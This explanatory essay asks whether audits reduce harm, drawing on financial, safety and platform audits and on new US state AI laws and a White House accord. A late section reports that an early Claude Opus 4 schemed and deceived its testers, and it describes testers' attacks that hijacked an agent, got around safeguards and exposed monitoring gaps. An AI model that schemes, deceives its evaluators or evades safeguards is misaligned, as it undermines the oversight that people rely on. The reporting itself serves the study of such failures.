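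Aviation gives individuals more protection when they report mistakes. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can send reports to NASA, which removes their names before publishing them for other pilots to learn from. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

When audits are completely secret, the people at risk can't act on them. The contractors in the trailers at Texas City could not read the warnings in the refinery's audits. A plant could publish each serious hazard, the deadline for repairing it and whether the company met that deadline, while keeping interview notes private. Financial auditors already give investors their opinion and keep their working papers private.

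An employee who speaks to an auditor has a stronger case for confidentiality than her employer does. California's SB 53 partly follows this principle. It protects AI workers who report catastrophic dangers, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and regularly update directors on what comes through it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators inside AI companies publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear route for escalating problems. An evaluator who found a dangerous gap could then take it to the board at once, without waiting for the next report.

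### A "superior" melon farm

Weeks before the outbreak became public, an auditor gave Jensen Farms 96 points out of 100 and the rating "superior". The auditor noted that the farm washed its melons in water without disinfectant. Congressional investigators later found that the audit measured farms against ordinary industry practice, not against the government's stricter but voluntary guidance. A shopper who learned of the rating would probably have concluded that the melons were safe to eat.

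The expectation gap is accountants' term for the difference between what people think an audit establishes and what it does establish. A clean opinion provides reasonable assurance about the accounts, but many investors believe it means the company is healthy and free of fraud. KPMG gave the British construction company Carillion a clean opinion in March 2017, and Carillion collapsed in January 2018.

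In 1993 Brenda Porter, an accounting researcher, divided the gap between what people expect of auditors and what auditors deliver into three parts. People may expect something no auditor could deliver at a reasonable cost, such as a guarantee against every fraud. The standards may demand less than people can reasonably expect. Or the auditor may fail to meet the standards. The remedies are, respectively, to explain audits better, tighten the standards and discipline the auditor. At Carillion the auditor had also done poor work, and the FRC fined KPMG £21 million in 2023. At Jensen Farms, much of the problem was the standard.

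AI audits are likely to have a wide gap at first between what an auditor's opinion covers and what the public thinks it covers. Suppose an auditor writes that a developer "complied in all material respects with its frontier AI framework". The opinion covers only compliance with a document the developer wrote. A newspaper may shorten it to "auditor clears new model", and the developer's sales staff have an incentive to repeat the headline. If the framework never mentions harm to children, the opinion gives parents no information about that risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects people.

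Accountants have tried to narrow the gap by writing longer reports, including the critical audit matters, but few investors read past the opinion. An AI auditor could state the limits of the audit in the opinion itself, which would make the opinion harder for the company to use in advertising. For example, the auditor could write: "The company followed its own rules for biological and cyber risks. We did not assess whether those rules are sufficient."

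### Graded opinions for online platforms

The European Union already applies graded audit opinions, a practice from accounting, to technology companies. Its Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines, with the strictest duties for those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to children, and take steps to reduce them. Once a year, each must also hire and pay an independent auditor to examine how it complies.

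On the European scale, the auditor rates a platform's compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative, then gives an overall opinion on the same scale. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that meets 79 of 80 duties therefore gets the same overall grade as one that meets none, so readers have to look at the conclusions on each duty. The scale has no equivalent of the qualified opinion that a financial auditor could give in such a case, which would show readers that the trouble was confined to one area.

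The Act is more precise about auditor independence than most proposals for AI audits. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must agree not to do so for the next 12. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or take a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises.

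If the opinion is anything other than positive, the auditor recommends specific changes. The platform then has one month to write an implementation report on what it will do. It can reject a recommendation but must give reasons and describe any alternative. Within three months of receiving the audit report, it publishes both reports. It may remove confidential material, but it sends the regulators the complete versions and explains the cuts.

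In the first round, published in late 2024, most of the overall opinions were negative, even though the auditors found that the companies met the majority of their duties. On some duties that the European Commission was already investigating, auditors declined to reach a conclusion, much as an accountant disclaims an opinion. Auditors had the most trouble with systemic risk, because the Act sets no limit on, for example, the risk a platform may pose to elections. They often used benchmarks the platform itself had defined. The negative opinions are encouraging, since the platforms paid the auditors, but on the broadest questions the auditors were mainly checking whether the companies followed the companies' own interpretation of the law.

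A negative opinion does not automatically lead to a fine. The Commission must establish a violation itself before it can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. It imposed its first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, partly because X's paid blue check marks misled users about who had been verified. Platforms answer to the public through the published reports and to the Commission through its investigations. The auditors' findings can help the Commission decide what to investigate.

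### Illinois requires an outside auditor

In July 2026, Illinois became the third American state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to make them hire outside auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits begin a year later and apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

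The developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must cover catastrophic risks and the measures against them, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations, and the risks of models that the developer uses only internally. The developer must also publish a report before it releases a new or substantially changed model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification.

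Each year the developer hires a qualified third party with no financial interest in the company and gives it the access it needs for the audit. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied and describes any material deviations. The lead auditor signs the report. In Britain, the partner in charge of a financial audit also signs in his or her own name. In the United States, the firm signs, and the partner's name appears in a separate filing with the PCAOB. A personal signature puts the auditor's reputation at risk, but it can't replace a section 302 certificate, because the auditor didn't run the company and can't answer for its decisions.

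The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and sends them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to a guide from the technology supplier Carahsoft. Some details clearly need to be redacted, such as the exact prompts that get past a filter. But if the developer could redact the description of a material deviation, readers might learn only that one existed. The overall conclusion and the seriousness of each deviation should stay visible, since both can be disclosed without helping an attacker.

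Latham & Watkins notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. People harmed by a model can't sue under it. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of a year's sales, while the European limit of 6% would be $600 million. A moderately thorough AI audit also costs about $1 million, by the estimate Brundage and colleagues gave in January, so a developer that refused to be audited would lose little money the first time.

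The report itself probably puts more pressure on a developer than the fine does. A report of a material deviation would give the attorney general evidence of a violation that the office might never have found alone. It would also reach customers, journalists and regulators elsewhere, so the developer could face questions from every state at once. This pressure works well when a developer has broken a promise, but not when the promise was too weak.

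### California and New York rely on disclosure

California and New York require large developers to publish their safety frameworks but do not require them to hire auditors. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill in 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on the same day as the Illinois law.

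| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
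| Largest fine | $1 million for each violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A law can hold managers accountable for what they publish without requiring audits. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. If a company claims that it ran ten tests but ran only nine, the attorney general can take it to court, but someone has to discover the missing test first. In California that will probably be an employee who speaks up or an investigator after an accident, while in Illinois an auditor will look for it every year.

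New York's approach has the advantage that its new office can build expertise in the field, and the Department of Financial Services has long experience supervising banks and insurers. An attorney general's office handles cases ranging from consumer fraud to pollution, and may have nobody who can judge whether a missed evaluation mattered.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and wanted AI companies to police themselves.

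Each company promised four layers of checks, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
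3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company corrects what they find.

The arrangement closely follows a listed company's management controls, internal auditors, outside auditor and audit committee. The third layer, however, covers only whether a control operates as the company intended, while an accountant would also check whether its design is good enough. For example, a filter that the company built to stop half of all dangerous requests is operating as intended if it stops half of them.

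The accord also doesn't define "independent", so a company could choose an evaluator that depends on it for most of its income. Anthropic applies a stricter test to itself that rules out financial and operational dependence as well as shareholdings. The other five companies may use different tests. The outside auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish anything.

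Commentators disagree about how much this matters. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a path to self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but says it leaves questions unanswered. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms for companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules about who may audit could bring her business, but the question is fair because no regulator licenses or inspects the auditors that these companies will hire.

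The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed to several dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
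| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Put minimum standards for those controls into effect | End of January 2027 |
| Aim to convene a committee of independent directors, who will check whether the company is keeping its promises | End of January 2027 |

A company can meet the December deadline for an auditor by signing a contract, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. Anthropic and OpenAI already have embedded assessors, so they may have little left to do. The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards are, so the auditor's first job may be to comment on drafts of them. That could be useful, but an accountant who helped write a client's controls would have trouble judging them independently. The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, the one step that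 would put the findings before people with authority over the managers.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, and companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. The leaders signed it personally, but they signed a promise to build robust controls, and they can say for a long time that the work is under way. By contrast, when an executive certifies last quarter's accounts under section 302, the statement is already true or false.

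Existing law may give the accord more force than its text does. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises, and shareholders can sue over false statements. The board committees could also matter, because Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the risks most critical to the business. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors over their oversight of aircraft safety, partly because the board had no committee responsible for it. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing rather than to the families of the people who died.

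A director of an AI company who ignored an auditor's warning would be in a weaker legal position than one who never received a warning. The committees may therefore make directors more careful even if nobody outside the company reads the reports. But directors answer to shareholders, whose interests overlap only partly with those of people a model might harm, and a court would get involved only after the harm had happened.

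The signatories acknowledged in the accord that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. If a signatory has no external auditor on 1 January 2027, the task force can complain, and the president can criticise the company in public. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but the state's attorney general cannot fine a developer for not having an auditor until a year later.

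## Evidence on whether audits reduce fraud and accidents

Lawmakers in Illinois and the signatories of the White House accord expect outside auditors to make AI companies safer. Older industries have used financial and safety audits long enough for researchers to study whether those audits reduce harm. Their effect depends heavily on who sends the auditor and whether anyone acts on the findings.

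An audit can reduce harm in three ways. The first is detection, in which the auditor finds a problem that others had missed, such as the $8 million of missing bicycles. The second is deterrence, in which managers who expect an audit repair a valve before the visit or decide not to cheat. The third is correction, in which the company fixes a fault because the auditor reported it. Detection is of little use if the company leaves the problem unfixed, as BP did at its Texas City refinery. Deterrence is the hardest to measure because researchers can't count frauds that never happened.

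### Why audited companies look better

Suppose 100 careful plants have two injuries each per year and 100 careless plants have four. If 80 of the careful plants but only 20 of the careless ones hire a safety auditor, the audited plants average 2.4 injuries and the rest average 3.6. The audited plants look a third safer even if the auditors achieved nothing. The comparison can also be biased against audits. If customers insist on audits only after an accident, audited plants may look dangerous even when their auditors do excellent work.

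The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) publishes figures that are easy to misread in this way. For its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), fraud examiners described 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their own employers. The report compares losses at employers that had a particular control with losses at those that didn't.

| Control | Median loss with the control | Median loss without it | Difference |
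|---|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% |
| External audit of the accounts | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 7% |

Writing a code of conduct is unlikely to halve an employer's losses. Employers that have one probably also have more accountants, better software and stricter managers. ACFE found that 95% of victim organizations with at least 100 employees had a code, compared with 57% of smaller ones. The same difference in resources could explain much of the 33% difference in losses associated with external audits. Surprise audits have a more plausible mechanism, since an employee can't tidy the records beforehand, but employers choose whether to use them, and those that do may differ from the rest in other ways.

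Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning audits at random, as in the Gujarat experiment. If they can't do that, they can look for a change in the law that started or ended mandatory audits for companies.

### Who uncovers fraud

External auditors found no more than 3% of the frauds in ACFE's data, although 83% of the victims had an external audit of their accounts. Internal auditors found 15%. Tips exposed 43%, and more than half of those tips came from employees.

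Most of these frauds were too small for a financial audit to catch, which makes the result less damning. The median loss was $104,000, about one-seventieth of the earlier $7 million threshold, and an auditor working to that threshold would not have designed tests to find a theft that small. Only 6% of ACFE's cases involved false financial statements, the kind of fraud auditors are mainly supposed to look for. The frauds external auditors did find were typically larger, with a median loss above $300,000.

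Large frauds against investors provide a fairer test. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 and removed those that looked frivolous. They read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first exposed the fraud. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's management or board.

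| Who revealed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the auditors' share of detections fell to 7% and the journalists' share rose to almost a quarter.

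Auditors had better access to the company's records than almost anyone else on the list, so lack of information can't be the whole explanation. Half of the auditors who revealed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out in some other way. The auditors who spoke up also didn't gain a significant number of new clients. Of the employees who revealed a fraud and gave their names, 82% alleged that they had been fired, forced out or moved to very different duties.

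Money can make up for some of these losses. An American who reports fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, which makes health care unusually rewarding for informants. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the share of frauds that auditors revealed rose from 6% to 24%. A new auditing standard in October 2002 had given them more responsibility for finding fraud. However, those percentages imply only about seven cases in the earlier period and nine in the later one. Auditors had also just seen Arthur Andersen collapse, so the new standard may explain only part of the rise.

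Both datasets also leave out the auditors' best work. When a company corrects its accounts to get the auditor's signature, there is no lawsuit, so researchers never see the case. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe frauds that insiders stopped early, that nobody caught, or that somebody decided not to attempt.

### How a low detection rate can still deter

The share of detected frauds that auditors catch does not show how much fraud audits deter. Suppose 1,000 managers would falsify their accounts if nobody checked them, and the prospect of an audit stops 800. Of the 200 who go ahead, auditors catch 20 and other people catch the rest. The auditors' share of detected frauds is 10%, although audits prevented 80% of the frauds. If audits had stopped nobody, and auditors had caught 100 of the 1,000 frauds and other people the rest, the auditors' share would also have been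 10%.

A small chance of being caught can deter fraud if the penalty is large. A manager who would gain $1 million from a fraud and lose $15 million if caught should expect to lose money if the chance of detection is above about 7%. But managers may not know the odds, and some are so desperate to save the company that they ignore them.

The economist Benjamin Olken measured deterrence directly in an experiment published in 2007, which covered more than 600 Indonesian villages building roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. Olken had officials in some villages told before construction started that their project would certainly be audited. Engineers later dug into the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and counted the gap between that estimate and the village's claimed spending as missing money. The promise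 of an audit cut missing money by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28%.

Most of the theft continued even where an audit was certain. Village officials also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, a practice auditors were less likely to challenge. Still, the fall in theft is good evidence of deterrence, because the engineers measured the roads themselves rather than relying on the auditors' reports. The auditors worked for the government, and villagers heard their findings at a public meeting, so officials risked more than a confidential letter to management.

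### Audits that companies choose and audits that the law imposes

Most private companies in the United States don't legally have to get an audit, so lenders deal with both audited and unaudited borrowers. The accounting researcher Michael Minnis compared the two groups in a 2011 paper and found that audited companies paid interest rates about 0.69 percentage points lower, which would save $34,500 a year on a $5 million loan. Part of the difference may exist because sounder companies choose to be audited.

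Minnis also found evidence that the audits improved the information itself. Lenders gave more weight to audited figures when they set interest rates. Accruals, amounts a company records before the cash arrives or leaves, predicted later cash flows better when an auditor had checked them.

In 2004, Britain stopped requiring audits at many private companies, which allowed Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman to separate the effect of being audited from the effect of choosing to be. Companies that kept their audits received better credit ratings afterwards. They had been audited before the change too, so the only new information was that they had chosen it. The ratings of companies that dropped their audits fell.

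A compulsory audit can't send that signal, because careful and careless companies alike must have one, but it can reach careless companies that would never have volunteered. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office compared American listed companies whose auditors had to examine their internal controls with smaller ones that Congress had exempted. The exempt companies generally had to correct their published accounts more often. This fits the idea that compulsory checks prevent errors, but smaller companies also have fewer accountants and might have made more mistakes anyway.

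### Random inspections in California

The best evidence on workplace safety comes from government inspections. California's safety agency picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Because the choice was random, the inspected workplaces should not have been more careful than the others to begin with.

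In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the comparison group. The researchers found no loss of jobs, wages or sales. Employers can hide a cut hand more easily than an amputation, so the large fall in costs makes it less likely that the inspected firms had simply stopped recording minor injuries.

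The figures may understate what the inspection programme achieved. All 818 workplaces knew that an inspector might come, and that threat may have prevented accidents in both groups. The study measures only the extra effect of an actual visit, and it can't separate the effect of employers correcting hazards from the effect of their fearing a second visit.

A state inspector differs from a paid auditor in almost every way that mattered in the earlier cases. The employer doesn't choose or pay the inspector, who normally arrives without warning and can fine the employer and require it to remove a hazard by a certain date. A consultant hired by the employer to check the same machines has none of these powers and may want the job again next year. The 9% figure is therefore weak evidence for paid audits and much stronger evidence for inspections backed by law.

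The study also measured ordinary injuries, which are common enough to count. Suppose a catastrophic accident happens once in every 10,000 workplace-years. Researchers would expect about 0.16 such accidents among 409 workplaces over four years, so they couldn't detect the effect of inspections even if inspections prevented all of them. A lower injury rate isn't reliable evidence that the risk of catastrophe has fallen, as BP's managers learned at Texas City.

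### Certified safety management systems

Certification resembles most safety audits more closely because companies pay for it. Much of the research covers OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 replaced in 2018. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, point out that such standards require only certain processes and procedures, so a certificate may not mean that fewer people get hurt.

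The working paper *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance* combines confidential records from some of the world's largest certifiers with American government data on injuries. Two certifiers have publicised the results. BSI reports that injuries and illnesses fell by 20% at certified workplaces compared with similar uncertified ones. Bureau Veritas reports that safer organisations were more likely to seek certification. Both companies sell certificates, but they are unlikely to have invented the second finding, because it means that part of the advantage existed before certification.

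Matching certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones removes some of this bias, but not all of it. A new plant manager who decides to get a certificate may also replace old machinery in the same year, and any drop in accidents due to the new machinery would look like an effect of the certificate.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, found that 211 listed American manufacturers became safer after certification than would have been expected without it. Their sales growth, productivity and profits also improved. Better safety management might raise profits by preventing stoppages, but better managers are another likely cause when everything improves at once. The gains were greatest where operations were complex and so tightly connected that a failure could spread quickly. Chemical plants fit that description, so the finding is somewhat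 encouraging for them.

Results from Spain are less favourable. Among 5,147 Spanish firms, certification was only loosely associated with lower accident rates, and it was most common in industries with more accidents. Careful firms seem to have been more likely to get certified in the United States, and firms in dangerous industries more likely to in Spain. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms would therefore overstate the benefit of certification in the United States and understate it in Spain.

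Together, these studies suggest that certification probably prevents some injuries at companies that want it. They give much less reason to expect the same at companies that get certified only because a customer demands it. Hutchinson and colleagues found that auditors seldom looked at the hazard itself, which may be one reason for the difference.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, for which Lam and colleagues developed their audit method, is the first real test of compulsory AI audits. It has applied to hiring and promotion software since July 2023. Mayuga (2025), who heads the city agency that enforces the law, told the city council that an employer may not use such software unless the software has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit.

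For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only software that replaces or substantially assists human judgment. Each employer decides for itself whether its software does. Two companies could use the same program, give its scores different weight, and reach opposite conclusions about whether they need an audit. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published report has no such software, decided that the law didn't apply, or is hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance".

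Almost all the impact ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. American employers commonly treat a lower ratio as a warning of discrimination. Auditors calculate the ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most successful group, so if a tool selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio for women is 0.84. An employer with a ratio of 0.6, though, would have had good reason not to publish its audit. The law doesn't forbid a low ratio, but publishing one could lead to a discrimination lawsuit. That could cost far more than the maximum fine for not publishing, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

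The city's enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. City officials had found one problem in the bias audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's hotline to report concerns about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the agency responsible.

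The comptroller's review led to some correction. The agency agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the hiring tools. But after two years of enforcement, nobody could say whether employers in New York were discriminating less. *Null Compliance* concluded that the law's design made that impossible to measure.

### What outside assessments changed at AI developers

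The clearest benefit of audits at frontier AI developers so far is that the developers have fixed problems outsiders found. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. It found two security flaws that an attacker could combine with another technique to take control of the agent's session, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed some of its filters and enforcement rules in response. Anthropic rebuilt part of its safeguards after government testers found a general method for getting past them. In 2026, OpenAI extended its internal monitoring after METR reported gaps in it.

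These changes are good evidence because each followed a specific finding. The cause of a change is often less clear. In May 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, which had schemed and deceived its testers unusually often. Anthropic released a later version that it had trained to behave better. But Anthropic's own staff had noticed similar problems in early versions and had not yet applied their fixes, so they might have made the same changes without Apollo.

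Each of these developers had invited the testers in and wanted to know about the flaws, like companies that volunteer for a safety certificate. Their willingness to fix problems is little evidence of how a reluctant developer would respond. A filter that blocks one more attack also may not have prevented any harm. Showing that it did would require knowing how many people would have used the attack and what they would have done with the answers.

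### Michael Power and the ritual of verification

In *The Audit Society* (1997), British accounting professor Michael Power offered a more troubling explanation for the popularity of audits. As Mökander recounts it, Power called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" and argued that although auditors do look into possible fraud, their main function is to reassure people.

Power was writing after audits had spread from companies to British hospitals, schools and universities. An outsider can't easily judge the quality of a doctor's care, so an auditor checks the hospital's system for controlling quality instead. The hospital learns to produce records that an auditor can check. Its staff may keep the paperwork separate from their real work, or start to neglect whatever the auditor doesn't measure. When something goes badly wrong, people usually blame the particular auditor and demand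 stricter audits, and seldom ask whether auditing works.

Lam and colleagues apply another of Power's ideas, the "regress of mistrust", to AI. People who distrust a company rely on its auditor, but they need a reason to trust the auditor, who must in turn be audited. In New York, job applicants who distrusted employers had to rely on bias auditors, then on the city agency that checked the audits, and finally on the state comptroller who checked the agency. Lam and colleagues partly blame secrecy. Most AI auditors don't publish their results or methods, often because clients insist on confidentiality, so outsiders can't tell which audits are good.

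Local Law 144 fits Power's description closely. Applicants saw few reports and almost no bad results, and the officials who checked compliance missed at least 16 of the possible problems that the comptroller found. The old audits in Gujarat also fit, because auditors reported that most of the plants exceeding the pollution limit were within it.

But the new audits in Gujarat are evidence against a general version of the argument. The same auditors reported much more truthfully when the plants no longer chose and paid them, and pollution fell. California's inspections reduced injuries, and the Indonesian audits reduced theft. Minnis's results challenge Power most directly, because financial audits are Power's main example of comfort and the audited figures predicted cash flows better than unaudited ones.

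The figures on who reveals fraud don't establish whether audits reduce it. Auditors' 10.5% share would be expected whether they mostly provided reassurance or deterred most of the managers who would otherwise have cheated. The Big Four's better inspection results are also of little help, because a conscientious auditor can gather enough evidence without preventing any fraud.

Researchers could tell which audits were useful only where they had a measure of the outcome that didn't come from the auditor. They used engineers' readings at the chimneys in Gujarat, samples of the road in Indonesia, and workers' compensation claims in California. In AI, a tester can repeat an attack after the developer has repaired its filter and see whether the attack still works. Nobody yet has a comparable measure of how much harm the models cause, or of how much more they would cause without outside checks.
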